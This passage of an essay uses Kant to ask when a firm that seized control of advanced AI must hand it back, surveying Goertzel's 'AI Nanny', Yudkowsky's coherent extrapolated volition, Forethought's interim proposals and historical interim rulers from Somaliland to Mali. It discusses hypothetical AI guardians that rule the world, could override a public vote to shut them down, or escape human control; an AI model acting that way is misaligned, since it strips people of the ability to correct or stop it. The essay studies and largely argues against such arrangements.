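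Reidar Maliks, in *Kant and the French Revolution*, argues that Kant's account of the revolution's two central phases distinguishes legitimate political transition from lawless popular rebellion. This suggests judging a doubtful regime by how its rulers got the power to make laws. If the previous legal authority handed it to them, the legal order continued even though the rulers changed. For example, if parliament votes to put the firm in charge of AI for two years, the firm is no longer unauthorized. If the rulers took the power themselves, one has to find out whether any legal order survived.

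Whether the firm may delay giving up control then depends on two facts. The first is whether public authority still functions. One could test this by asking whether a court can hear a complaint against the firm and have its ruling carried out. If a judge orders the firm to restore a hospital's access to its systems and the access comes back, public authority functions. The firm's refusal to obey should not count as a failure of the court. The second is whether removing the firm would destroy the authority of the courts and the legislature. A fall in the firm's profits, or even in the quality of everyone's software, is not enough.

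Where public authority functions and would survive the firm's removal, the firm must immediately give up control or submit to that authority. Submitting will often be better, because the machines can keep running while someone else makes the decisions. Britain's East India Company, which governed Bengal, kept running its affairs there after Parliament put it under a government board in 1784. But nobody in Bengal could vote for that Parliament. A firm that submits only to its home government likewise gives people abroad no say in the rules they live under.

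The case is harder if public authority still functions but would collapse without the firm. The courts and the power grid may depend on the firm's systems, or the firm may be the only party able to hold off a rival's unsafe system. Kant's reason for delay then applies to switching the systems off, but not to obeying the legislature. The firm must follow the legislature's orders immediately, and it may withdraw gradually if those orders allow it. This holds even if the firm deliberately made itself indispensable, since the people who depend on its systems should not lose their courts because of what the firm did.

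If no other public authority functions and the firm runs the only courts, the comparison with the king holds, and the firm may keep the legal order going while reforming it. If the firm runs no courts either and only imposes its will, there is no legal order for the permission to protect. The firm must then stop using people as it likes and help them establish a legal order.

These facts can change while the firm is in control. Suppose an attack scatters a country's parliament, and the firm keeps the courts open under a five-year plan for handing them back. After eight months the parliament meets again and can govern. The firm then loses its permission to hold control on its own authority, even though its plan has more than four years to run.

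## The view that control should be kept until the danger has passed

Defenders of this view argue that the firm took control because advanced AI was dangerous, so it should keep control until the danger has passed, whether or not parliament can meet again. They compare the firm to a passenger who knows the waters and takes the wheel when a ship's captain collapses in a narrow channel. She keeps the wheel until the ship reaches open water, even if the captain wakes up sooner.

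Someone who holds power on these terms is a guardian, and a guardian can have serious reasons for keeping control. Suppose that in March the firm gives up its power to block unsafe systems, but the public agency that takes over needs until autumn to hire people who can use it. A rival that has been waiting could finish its system in the summer. The transfer is risky even without a rival, because more people in more buildings will have access to the most dangerous files, and the newcomers won't know which warnings matter. Even if the transfer goes well, voters who have never had to think about such a technology may elect a government that promises to drop the safeguards because they are expensive. Any of these events could lead to an irreparable disaster, while waiting another year seems to do no harm beyond the delay itself.

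A guardian can believe all this and sincerely accept that the control must end. Several writers on AI have proposed this kind of temporary control. Their proposals differ most in how the control would end and who would check.

### A nanny for two hundred years

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel proposed the most literal guardian in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He thought that nobody could stop technology from advancing, and that each advance would let smaller groups do greater damage. Nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably treat people well. He therefore suggested first building a more modest one, about as far above humans as humans are above apes, and giving it worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots. It would suppress dangerous technologies while people worked out how to manage the "Singularity", the point at which machine intelligence far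 exceeds our own. He chose the word "nanny" because a nanny watches over children while they grow up and then leaves.

The Nanny would have a built-in goal of giving up control of the world within 200 years, a number Goertzel admits is arbitrary. If people had not solved the problem by then, they could launch the Nanny again for another couple of centuries. If they solved it after 20 years, they would have to wait out the other 180, and he recommends patience. The date therefore does not depend on whether the danger has passed. The Nanny would then hand control to a more intelligent AI, so people would not be in charge even if it left on time.

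Goertzel names no outside body to check the Nanny. He wants it to be open-minded when thoughtful people suggest that it has misread its goals, though he concedes that it might misread this instruction too. He also compares it to a clever person supervising a room full of chimps. The comparison explains why nobody could outwit the Nanny, but it undermines the nanny metaphor because chimps, unlike children, never become able to take over from their supervisor.

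He acknowledges that a Nanny could come to power only if the leading governments cooperated or one party installed it without asking anyone else, and he finds both conceivable. He calls the idea odious but defends it by saying that government is odious too, but necessary. Kant would agree that people need government, but he thinks they need it to provide a common judge whose rulings bind everyone, whereas the Nanny's subjects could only offer it suggestions.

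Goertzel's later article, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, includes a version that would hold back the Singularity "eternally", without even a promise to give up control. LessWrong's *Nanny AI* summarizes a technical objection from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon. They argue that making a Nanny safe would require solving most of the problems it was supposed to give people time to solve, in which case it would arrive about when people stopped needing it.

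### A guardian that follows our better wishes

Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004) describes a guardian that is supposed to have no agenda of its own. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superhuman AI, proposed that such an AI should work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up farther together. For example, suppose Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. Handing him box A gives him what he asked for but not what he wanted. The AI would act on the wishes that most of these improved people shared.

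The AI's control would fade as people matured. Once they were wise enough for their actual decisions to match their improved wishes, their direct votes would determine what it did. Yudkowsky gives no date for this change because he expects it to follow from the design.

The AI would do most of the checking itself. If it found that people's improved wishes were against the whole scheme, it would replace itself with something they preferred or shut down in an orderly way. Yudkowsky also considers a "Last Judge", a tolerant and broad-minded person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer yes or no before anyone set the AI irrevocably in motion. He does not propose a similar judge for deciding when people have grown up.

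The orderly shutdown protects people less than it seems to. If everyone alive voted tomorrow to switch the AI off, but it predicted that they would later be horrified by the result, that prediction could override their vote. Kant's original contract also relies on what people could agree to, but passing that test does not give anyone a right to rule.

Yudkowsky would not let human beings use his argument. He writes that if Fred has heard the case and still disagrees, "that settles it", and that nobody should believe a politician who claims to know Fred's real wishes better than Fred does. He thinks a superhuman AI calls for different precautions. But the directors of a firm are in the politician's position, so they could not justify keeping control by saying that a wiser public would want them to. In a later account, *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky recommends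 the scheme, even for an AI, only to people who are "extremely confident" that they can make the AI pursue such a complicated goal.

### Interim arrangements with a date

More recent proposals give governments a larger role. *AGI and World Government* (2026), from the research organization Forethought, considers what would follow if one project were first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. If progress then became fast enough, the project might gain such a large lead that it in effect became a world government. Forethought tentatively recommends that such a project start under an explicitly interim arrangement, with a binding agreement to renegotiate it after a set number of years. It reasons that people would design a permanent system badly now, and would do better after more thought and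 with AI's help.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the philosopher William MacAskill, includes a draft treaty under which a group of democracies would develop AGI together, on the model of Intelsat, the international satellite organization. The members would have to make definitive arrangements within five years of AGI's arrival or by 2045, whichever came sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide when AGI had arrived. Unlike a guardian's promise, this deadline applies whether or not the danger has passed, and the 2045 limit prevents members from extending the interim period forever by denying that AGI has arrived.

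MacAskill also gives the partners ways to restrain one another. The leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Nobody could decrypt the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, unless two-thirds of the founding members agreed. These checks are mainly meant to stop the United States from taking over the project.

They would do less to make the interim period end. The draft says that definitive arrangements "will be made" by the deadline, but not what happens if the members cannot agree on any. Amending the treaty would take two-thirds of the votes and the United States would hold 52%, so it could block every replacement and leave the interim arrangement running. MacAskill also concedes that the small group of founders would be unjust to most of the world's population.

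MacAskill has also proposed a much shorter interval. In *Idea: the intelligence explosion convention* (2026), once an expert panel confirmed that AI had crossed an agreed threshold, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and call an international convention. It is easy to check whether a month has passed, but that limit applies only to the pause, and the convention would still have to decide who controls AI afterwards.

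MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord have also promoted a "long reflection", a stable period, safe from catastrophe, in which people debate what the best society would be. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill treats it as one example of a waystation from which humanity could steer toward a very good future. He gives no end date and does not say who would declare the period over. These omissions are harmless if the people reflecting also govern themselves, but they would be more worrying if a firm kept order in the meantime, because MacAskill suggests that a waystation should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn it.

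### A state that others might swallow

Kant comes closest to the guardian's view in the first appendix to *Perpetual Peace* (8:373). He says nobody can demand that a state give up its constitution, even a despotic one, as long as other states might swallow it at once. The state may put off reform until a better opportunity. This goes beyond the permission to wait until things are ripe, since the people may be entirely ready for a republic and still have to wait because of their neighbours.

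The permission is narrower than it first appears. Kant's word for "at once" is again *sofort*, so a neighbour who may become dangerous in ten years does not justify delay. He adds in brackets that the despotic constitution is the stronger one against foreign enemies, so if a republic would defend the country as well, the danger is no reason to delay reform. He also allows the delay *bei jenem Vorsatz*, "with that resolve", which means the ruler must still intend the reform.

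Kant's readers in 1795 had a nearby example of reform under threat. Poland adopted a reformed constitution in May 1791, Russia invaded a year later to undo it, and by the end of 1795 Russia, Prussia and Austria had divided up the whole country. A guardian could say that reform provoked the attack, but Poland had not been safe without reform either. The same neighbours had already taken a large part of it in 1772, when a single deputy could still block any law, and the reformers of 1791 wanted a stronger state.

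A firm with decisive control over AI can't easily claim the exception. If it can stop every rival, no rival is about to take anyone over, and if it can't, it lacks the control it says it must keep.

The guardian can answer that the firm can stop rivals only while it stays in charge, and that a handover would give them an opening. This is a fair answer, but it supports handing over the blocking system intact, along with the staff who run it. Engineers can block a rival on a minister's orders just as they can on a director's. The minister may take longer to give those orders, and MacAskill lists bureaucracy as a reason an international project might fall behind its competitors. So the firm would have to show that public control would be slower by enough to matter.

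Kant's exception protects a state's independence, so a firm that wants to keep control until the danger has passed would also have to show that someone could lose more than a market. A firm overtaken by a competitor loses customers, but its country still has its courts. Where a parliament functions, only parliament may cite the danger and decide what to postpone, and the firm can at most give evidence.

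### Rivals who are always a few months behind

The guardian's argument from competition depends partly on how close the rivals are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this for "open-weight" models, which anyone can download and run. For each one, it gives the number of days since a publicly available closed model first scored as well on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched the score Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier open models had similar gaps when they came out: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3.

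Other measurements are broadly similar. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average gap of four months since January 2026. Barry puts the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. The leading closed developers are even closer to one another. In October, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared the top score on Epoch's index, with Google's not far behind. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, but on the public evidence no company has a lead as large as the hypothetical firm's.

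An exception that lasted as long as rivals were close would have covered the whole period since mid-2024, and it is hard to see when it would end. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that the gap "resets every release cycle". Interconnects AI, a newsletter, describes open models as being in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep improving.

The lead could still grow. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. But a growing lead would not end the guardian's control either. The guardian says it cannot risk letting go while rivals are three months behind, and if they fall three years behind, it can say that its control is working and should continue.

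Followers can also be dangerous without catching up. Bogaart and colleagues report a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, studied security fixes that had not yet reached users and built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The guardian is right that a danger remains even when the leader is well ahead. But this danger will last as long as people can download such models. Just as a state can't postpone its constitution until burglary ends, the guardian can't keep control until this danger has passed.

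MacAskill has a better use for a lead. A project that is far enough ahead can stop for a few months at a crucial moment to check that its systems are safe. But the lead runs out if everyone else keeps working. A developer that is 93 days ahead and pauses for a month has about two months left. That is enough for MacAskill's one-month convention, but not for a five-year interim period.

Every competitor can also plead danger from the others. Kant describes the same problem with standing armies, whose constant readiness for war threatens other states and drives them to arm without limit. He wants states to form a league that keeps the peace among its members without ruling over them, and he thinks it could begin when one powerful and enlightened people becomes a republic that others can join. A ruler who pleads foreign danger should therefore be working to reduce it instead of waiting for it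 to pass. The strongest party is best placed to start because it has the least reason to fear being taken over. A leading AI firm could open its own systems to inspection and offer its rivals a share in making the rules, which would give them less reason to race.

### Learning to walk

The guardian also worries that the public is unprepared. Kant addresses this worry in a footnote to *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793), at 6:188. He says he is uncomfortable when even clever men claim that a people working toward civil freedom is not ripe for it, that a landowner's serfs are not ripe for freedom, or that human beings in general are not ripe for freedom of belief. He argues that on this assumption freedom would never come, because people can ripen for it only by being free. Their first attempts will be crude, and more dangerous than living under someone else's orders and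 care, but Kant sees no other way to learn.

In the footnote, Kant also concedes that rulers may put off freeing people for a very long time if circumstances force them to. But he rejects the principle that the people under their control are unfit for freedom and that rulers may withhold it forever. So a guardian may justify delay by saying that a rival would attack during the handover, if this is true, but not by saying that people who have never governed AI are incapable of governing it, since its own rule has kept them from practicing.

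In *What Is Enlightenment?* Kant suggests how guardians come to believe that their wards are incapable. The guardians first make their "domestic animals" stupid and keep them in a baby-walker, then point out how dangerous it would be to walk alone. Taylor explains that they do this because people who think for themselves would eventually threaten the guardians' power. But the same incapacity can develop without a plot. If the firm's systems draft every regulation for ten years, few officials will still be able to draft one, and the firm can then honestly report that the government is not ready.

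Kant accepts some kinds of support. Taylor quotes a passage from *Religion* in which Kant compares religious tradition to a toddler's leading-strings, which serve well for a time but become a fetter when the child reaches adolescence.

*What Is Enlightenment?* also gives a rough idea of how long support may last. Kant imagines clergymen who want to bind themselves and their people to an unchangeable creed, and he calls such a contract void because one age may not prevent the next from extending its knowledge. A people could accept a provisional order for a "definite short time" (8:39), in expectation of a better one, if everyone remained free to criticize it in public, but not an order that nobody may question, even for a single lifetime. Kant is writing about religion, but he applies a general test, whether a people could impose such a law on itself. Goertzel's Nanny, with its 200-year term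 and strong inhibition against changing its goals, would almost certainly fail this test. MacAskill's five-year limit comes much closer to passing.

Kant's objection to paternal rulers fits some guardians better than others. In *Theory and Practice* (8:290–291) he contrasts paternal government with "patriotic" government, in which everyone, including the head of state, regards the country as something to preserve and pass on, not to use as they please. A firm that only blocks unsafe systems can reasonably deny that it is paternal, because it protects people and lets them pursue happiness in their own way. The Nanny has a weaker defence, since Goertzel also tells it to abolish disease and scarcity. But any guardian becomes paternal if it alone decides when its wards have grown up. Even a father lacks that power, because the law sets the age at which his daughter becomes an adult, whatever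 he thinks of her judgment.

### Mistakes that nobody could undo

Kant thought the danger of walking alone was not so great, because people would learn after a few falls. The guardian's best reply is that some falls would kill everyone. A parliament can repeal a bad tax, but if it allows the release of an AI system that helps a small group engineer a plague, or one that escapes human control altogether, there may be nobody left to learn from the mistake. Yudkowsky gives the example of an AI trained to make humans smile that goes on to cover the solar system with tiny smiling faces. MacAskill thinks decisions made during the transition to superhuman AI could set the course of the future indefinitely.

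This reply is strong because Kant's claim that people ripen by trying assumes that they can try again. He had no reason to consider a technology that might make a second attempt impossible.

But installing a guardian can also be a mistake that nobody can undo. Goertzel imagines someone discovering a fatal flaw in the Nanny shortly after it starts, when people can no longer stop it, and offers no answer beyond "Oops". Yudkowsky takes the problem more seriously and warns against building one-way steps into an AI's starting design, because the programmers would have to get them right on the first try. The same warning applies to a firm whose control becomes harder to end each year as people lose the skills to replace it.

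Only some of the firm's decisions could lead to irreversible mistakes. If a public body sets the price of access too high or decides a complaint wrongly, it can correct the error the next year and will probably learn from it. A learner driver steers through real traffic while an instructor is ready to use a second brake. In the same way, people could start making most of the rules for AI now, even if they are not yet ready to make the most dangerous decisions alone.

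In those decisions, people should most fear a mistake by a single party, including a guardian acting alone. MacAskill's rule that decryption needs two-thirds of the founding members protects against a guardian's errors as well as a public's. Requiring that much agreement for an emergency stop could be fatal, so stopping a system should require less agreement than releasing one. A mistaken stop is also usually easier to correct than a mistaken release, unless the system is holding off an attack at the time.

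A firm that takes irreversible mistakes seriously can therefore immediately give up sole control over releasing its model's weights, by requiring several keys for any release and holding only one of them. It may have good reason to hold that key for a while, but someone else should decide when the firm has to hand it over.

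## What past interim rulers did with deadlines

A firm that agrees to give up control of advanced AI could accept a fixed date or a condition, such as a public agency being able to do the firm's job. Or it could merely promise to leave when the time is right. Interim rulers have held power on each of these terms, and their actions are better evidence of how such terms work than their intentions.

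The United Nations gave Italy ten years to run Somaliland. A treaty let the United States dominate the satellite organization Intelsat until its members agreed on permanent terms. Army officers in Portugal and Mali took power by force and then promised elections, so their cases are the closest of the four to that of an unauthorized steward.

### Ten years for Somaliland

British troops took Italian Somaliland, in the Horn of Africa, in 1941, and Italy gave up its claim to the colony in the peace treaty of 1947. The victors could not agree what to do with it, so they referred the question to the UN. In September 1949 the Soviet Union proposed that the colony become independent after five years of direct UN trusteeship, according to a UN General Assembly document from the debate.

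The Assembly chose to bring Italy back, over the fierce opposition of the Somali Youth League, the main independence party, but it set a deadline. Its resolution of 21 November 1949, *Question of the disposal of the former Italian colonies*, said the territory would become independent ten years after the Assembly approved a trusteeship agreement. The Assembly approved the *Trusteeship Agreement for the Territory of Somaliland under Italian administration* (1951) on 2 December 1950. Italy's authority would therefore end by 2 December 1960, whether or not Italy thought the Somalis were ready.

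Italy could not extend the term by itself, and other states monitored its administration. An Advisory Council with members from Colombia, Egypt and the Philippines sat in Mogadishu, the capital. The UN's Trusteeship Council in New York examined Italy's annual reports, received petitions from the inhabitants and sent missions to the territory.

The deadline seems to have changed what Italy did. Trunji (2018), in *The process of drafting the 1960 Somali Constitution*, notes that the trusteeship agreement left it unclear whether Italy had to prepare a constitution or could leave that to the independent government. The administration began drafting one anyway because it wanted the text ready before independence. Somalis had also elected a legislative assembly in 1956, four years before the deadline. Like the king who trained no judges, a ruler without a deadline could have cited the missing constitution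 as a reason to stay.

Italy left Somaliland five months before its deadline. In December 1959 the General Assembly, with Italy's agreement, moved independence forward to 1 July 1960. The UN Trusteeship Council's *Date of independence of the Trust Territory of Somaliland under Italian administration* (1960) followed on 7 June, and on 1 July the territory became independent and united with neighbouring British Somaliland.

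Italy and Ethiopia had not settled the border between Somaliland and Ethiopia by independence, and the new state fought Ethiopia over its claims there in 1964 and again in 1977–78. In October 1969 army officers led by Siad Barre overthrew the elected government, and Barre ruled until 1991. The deadline got power handed over, but the constitution lasted only nine years. It's hard to know whether a later date would have helped. Another decade of Italian rule might have trained more officials, but it would not obviously have settled the border or made the army more obedient.

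### The territories without a date

Somaliland was the only one of the eleven UN trust territories whose administrator accepted a date for independence at the outset. For the others, the UN Charter required progress toward self-government or independence as suited each territory's circumstances and its people's wishes. The administering power had a large say in whether its territory met that condition.

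Somaliland had a deadline but did not become independent well before the rest, so dates were not all that mattered. British Togoland joined Ghana in 1957, and the French-run parts of Togoland and Cameroon became independent in the first half of 1960. The British Cameroons, Tanganyika, Western Samoa and Ruanda-Urundi followed by July 1962. Colonial rule was collapsing across Africa, and administrators there gave way with or without a deadline.

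The remaining three trust territories took longer. Nauru became independent in 1968 and New Guinea, as part of Papua New Guinea, in 1975. The United States ran the Trust Territory of the Pacific Islands, which had military value, and its last part, Palau, left trusteeship only in 1994. Where political pressure was weaker, or the administrator had a strong reason to stay, the Charter's condition allowed decades of delay. Nobody had set a deadline for these territories, where one would have mattered most.

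Tanganyika shows the risk of setting a date too cautiously. In 1954 a UN visiting mission suggested that it could be ready to govern itself in 20 to 25 years. Britain objected to any timetable, and Tanganyika became independent seven years later, in 1961. If Britain had treated the mission's figure as a promise to stay that long, the date would have delayed independence. Somaliland's ten-year term worked as a limit because the Assembly could shorten it.

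In the same 1949 resolution, the Assembly also required Libya, then under British and French administration, to become independent by 1 January 1952. Libya did so on 24 December 1951. The Assembly set both deadlines without governing either territory, and both administrations would have needed its consent to stay on.

### An interim agreement that stayed in force

Intelsat also had a date, but the law did not change when the date passed.

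In 1964 the United States was far ahead of its allies in building and launching communications satellites. Congress had created a private company, Comsat, to develop a worldwide system. Other governments wanted a share of it but could not build a rival soon, and the Europeans expected to have more bargaining power once their industries had grown. These governments therefore accepted American leadership on interim terms. The treaty took effect on 20 August 1964 (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966).

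Comsat began with 61% of the ownership and the votes. The treaty limited how much newcomers could dilute the founders, so Comsat's share could not fall below about 50.6%. It also managed the system from day to day. The other members could decide nothing important without Comsat, but Comsat also needed some support from them, because approval of important matters required the votes in favour to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points.

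The treaty required the members to reconsider all this. According to an American paper in *Intelsat Documents and Position Papers, 1967-1969*, Article IX obliged the governing committee to recommend permanent arrangements by 1 January 1969. The United States then had to call a conference, but the members only had to aim for permanent terms by 1 January 1970. If they missed that date, the interim agreement stayed in force until something replaced it, so a member that liked the interim terms lost nothing by negotiating slowly.

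Abbott Washburn, who helped lead the American delegation, recalled in an oral history that Intelsat had started with 11 mostly industrialized countries and had about 69 members by the time of the conference. The newer members had not agreed to the 1964 bargain and had less reason to defend it.

Comsat had done the job well. Its own chronology of its first ten years dates full global coverage to 1969, and that success gave its supporters an argument for keeping it. According to a statement in *Statements of Committee II of the Plenipotentiary Conference on Definitive Arrangements* (1969), the consortium had worked effectively through an agent under the interim terms, with Comsat signing contracts on its behalf, and could continue to do so under the permanent ones. Any competent steward can make this argument, and it gets stronger the longer the steward stays, because nobody else builds up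 a record to compare.

The members finally opened a permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), for signature on 20 August 1971. Under the treaty, no member could cast more than 40% of the votes on the new board, and the board could override a large member if all but three governors agreed. Comsat would also lose its management role, but only after a contract that ran for six more years.

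This treaty had a stricter deadline. It could never take effect unless enough states ratified it within eighteen months of its opening for signature. Governments were still joining in January and February 1973, according to the United Nations treaty record. The treaty took effect on 12 February, eight days before the deadline.

The members missed the soft target of January 1970 by three years and narrowly met the hard one. This is only one pair of deadlines, and ratifying a text is easier than negotiating it, but the difference is at least what one would expect if governments respond to the consequences of being late. American control took longer to decline. Comsat lost its built-in majority in 1973 and its management contract in 1979, fifteen years after the interim agreement began.

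The United States had a strong reason not to stall forever, because Comsat's satellites were worth little without foreign partners on the ground. A satellite call from New York to Paris, for example, needed an antenna in France, and the French government decided who could operate it. The partners could not launch a comparable system in 1964, but they could make the American one less useful, and each new member added to their bargaining power.

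Intelsat's interim agreement included a fallback in case the parties failed to agree, but the fallback favoured whoever was already in charge. MacAskill's draft treaty for AGI has no provision for a failure to agree.

### Portugal's twelve months

On 25 April 1974 a small group of Portuguese officers calling itself the Armed Forces Movement overthrew the country's dictatorship and took power without authorization. Their coup ended 48 years of authoritarian rule (Rato 2000, *As Forças Armadas e a Democracia Portuguesa, 1974-1982*). The officers' programme committed them to a constituent assembly within twelve months, elected by direct and secret ballot. Fonseca describes this as the programme's main political objective. In May the new rulers attached the programme to a constitutional law, so the promise became part of the legal basis on which they governed.

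No outside body could enforce it. The checks were the newly legal parties, a free press, crowds in the streets and disagreements among the officers. Portugal's NATO allies were also watching, and many feared a communist takeover.

The officers kept the date almost exactly. They moved the election from 12 April to 25 April 1975, the anniversary of their own coup, after a coup attempt by conservative officers failed in March. RTP Madeira, a Portuguese public broadcaster, reports that 91.7% of about 6.2 million registered voters took part. Fourteen parties and coalitions competed, and all had time on television and radio.

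The officers did not hand over power that day, though. The assembly could write a constitution but could not choose a government. Two weeks before the vote, the officers had also persuaded the main parties to sign a pact guaranteeing the military a lasting political role. Over the summer, radical and moderate officers struggled for control of the country. On 25 November 1975, part of the armed forces, in what Rato calls a close alliance with the democratic parties, ended the revolutionary period. The assembly adopted the constitution on 2 April 1976, and voters elected a parliament three weeks later. A Council of the Revolution, made up of officers, could still block laws it judged unconstitutional until parliament abolished it in 1982.

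The promised date therefore covered only the first stage of a handover that took eight years, but that stage affected the rest. In 1975 the Socialists won about 38% of the vote and the Communists, who were closer to the radical officers, about 12.5%. Officers who claimed to act for the people now had to explain why voters had preferred other parties. When the moderates' struggle with the radicals reached its crisis in November, the moderates had elected allies. If the officers had postponed the vote until the country was calm, which would have been easy to justify in March, the radicals would have faced no elected assembly.

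*25 de abril de 1974* contrasts the programme of the officers who took power in Portugal in 1974 with that of the soldiers who took power there in 1926. The soldiers of 1926 called for order, morality and efficient administration, but they had no plan for the regime that would follow their supposedly transitional dictatorship. António de Oliveira Salazar, a civilian, did have a plan, and his authoritarian state absorbed their dictatorship. The officers of 1974 made restoring democracy a concrete priority from the start.

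The officers of 1974 were tired of fighting colonial wars in Africa, and many of them wanted a democracy, so they may have named a date because they already meant to leave. If so, copying them by setting a date would do little to change the plans of rulers who meant to stay. At most, the programme made it harder for the officers to delay, because everyone in the country knew what they had promised and by when.

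### Mali's moving date

Mali's rulers also named a date several times. Soldiers detained President Ibrahim Boubacar Keïta on 18 August 2020, after months of protests, and he resigned. Inclusive Peace's *Sahel Military Rule 2025 Status Update* (2026) records that the junta then agreed to a transition under civilian leaders the military appointed. In May 2021 Colonel Assimi Goïta dismissed them and made himself president of the transition. He still held that title in late 2026.

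| When | What the rulers proposed or promised | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | A transition of 18 months, with elections on 27 February 2022 | No vote |
| Around New Year 2022 | Up to five more years, with a presidential election in 2026 | West African governments refused and imposed sanctions |
| June 2022 | An end to the transition on 26 March 2024, with a presidential election in February 2024 | In September 2023 the rulers postponed the election without naming a new date |
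| July 2025 | Five more years for Goïta, renewable | No election timetable by late 2026 |

The main outside check was the regional bloc, the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS). In January 2022 its members closed their borders with Mali, suspended most trade and froze the government's assets at the regional central bank. Six months later, after the junta had agreed to leave by March 2024, ECOWAS lifted most of these measures. The pressure got the junta to set a date but not to hold an election, partly because ECOWAS gave up its leverage in return for a timetable that the junta could later ignore.

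In January 2024 the junta removed the check altogether when Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger, all under military rule, announced that they were leaving ECOWAS. The deadline passed in March. The Wilson Center's *Is West Africa Headed Toward a Protracted Military Transition?* describes how ECOWAS worked with the region's juntas on transitional charters and how the transitions stalled. Soumahoro's *AU and REC challenges in supporting post-coup transitions* finds that the African Union and the regional blocs struggle to enforce such timetables.

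The government cited technical reasons for postponing the 2024 election, including a dispute with a French company over the civil registry. Such problems can be real, but the same government had organized a national referendum on a new constitution in June 2023, when it wanted one. Journal du Mali's *Constitution : 3 ans après, le retour aux urnes en question* (2026) observes that three years later, that constitution was still operating alongside a transition with no fixed end date.

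In 2025 Mali's rulers stopped postponing the date and replaced it with a condition. The European Parliament (2025) recorded that the authorities dissolved all political parties on 13 May and that ministers approved a renewable mandate for Goïta on 11 June. Goïta signed the law in July. According to AFP's *Mali junta chief approves law giving him unlimited mandate* (2025), he may renew his five-year term "as many times as necessary" without an election. International IDEA's *Mali's new charter allows unlimited terms for junta leader* (2025) adds that he may do so until the country achieves "pacification". An appointed council unanimously adopted the text, which also allows Goïta and his ministers to stand in future elections. The original charter had barred the transition's president from standing.

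This is close to the guardian's offer to stay until the danger has passed, and it has the same fault, that whoever benefits from the danger decides when it is over. Worse, the condition rewards failure, since a junta loses its reason to rule if it wins the war but can renew its mandate while it is losing.

The danger in Mali is real. Global Rift's *The Sahel's Juntas Promised Security. They Delivered a Siege* (2026) reports that jihadists killed the defence minister with a car bomb in April 2026 and then announced a blockade of Bamako, the capital. allAfrica's *Mali* (2026) carried an account that the jihadists struck a post on the edge of Bamako in September, days before Goïta gave a speech praising the transition's achievements. On 24 November, Alwihda Info's *Mali : le président réunit l'ensemble du commandement militaire* (2026) still described him as president of the transition and reported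 that he was meeting his commanders to set priorities for the war.

The siege may make a fair election impossible in parts of Mali today, and a defender of the junta could point to that. But Mali elected a president in 2018 during the same insurgency, and a war does not require a government to abolish every party. *Malí* (2026), in the Spanish defence ministry's magazine *Revista Española de Defensa*, concludes that the regime's main aim is its own survival. The renewable mandate is a problem whatever the rulers' motives, because honest and dishonest rulers could use it in the same way.

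Journal du Mali's *Six ans après, ce que la transition a changé* (2026) noted in August that a transition announced for 18 months had lasted six years and that there was still no timetable for elected institutions. In 2022, Mali's neighbours rejected a five-year plan as far too slow, but even that plan would have brought a presidential election by the end of 2026.

### Elections after other coups

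Mali and Portugal are extreme cases, and larger studies help show what is usual. *Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov, 2011) examines whether a competitive election followed within five years of each successful coup from 1960 to 2004. An election counted as competitive if the opposition could run, more than one party could exist and the leader's office was at stake. Such an election followed 25% of the 167 coups of 1960–1990 and 74% of the 43 coups of 1991–2004.

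They also found that the coup leader was out of power after 78% of post-coup elections during the Cold War (55 cases) and 76% of later ones (29 cases).

The coup makers' side may have won some of the other three-quarters. In the later period the sitting leader, who need not have been the coup leader, was replaced in only 51% of 33 elections. Some of the leaders who stayed in office were probably allies of the people who had seized power, but the data do not show how many. The samples are also small. If four of the 29 later elections had had the opposite result, the share of coup leaders out of power would have changed by about 14 percentage points.

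Goemans and Marinov use a simple model to explain the change after 1990 by foreign pressure. Suppose keeping power is worth 1 to a coup leader and losing it is worth 0. Let *β* be the chance of keeping power without an election, and let *t* be the value to the leader of the policies voters would choose. The leader calls an election only if *β* is less than *t*. An officer who has an 80% chance of keeping power, and who values the voters' likely choice at 0.5, will refuse an election. If foreign donors cut off the money that pays the army and the chance drops to 40%, the same officer does better by calling one.

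The evidence fits this fairly well. After the Cold War, but not during it, countries that depended more on Western aid were more likely to hold competitive elections after a coup. In Niger, aid made up about 80% of the government's operating budget, and the officer who took power there in 1999 quickly assured the European Union that elections would follow. *Coups and Democracy* (Marinov and Goemans 2013), the published version of the study, reaches the same conclusion about aid. The link isn't proof, since dependence on aid may go together with other things that push rulers toward elections, but the lack of a link during the Cold War makes the explanation more believable.

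Whom the coup removed also matters. Grewal and Kureshi (2018), in *How to sell a coup*, studied military coup regimes from 1946 to 2014 and argue that leaders who overthrow an elected government are less likely to hold elections, unless they have ties to American military aid. Portugal's officers had removed a dictatorship, so an election vindicated them. Goïta and his colleagues had removed an elected president, and a free election might have returned his party to power.

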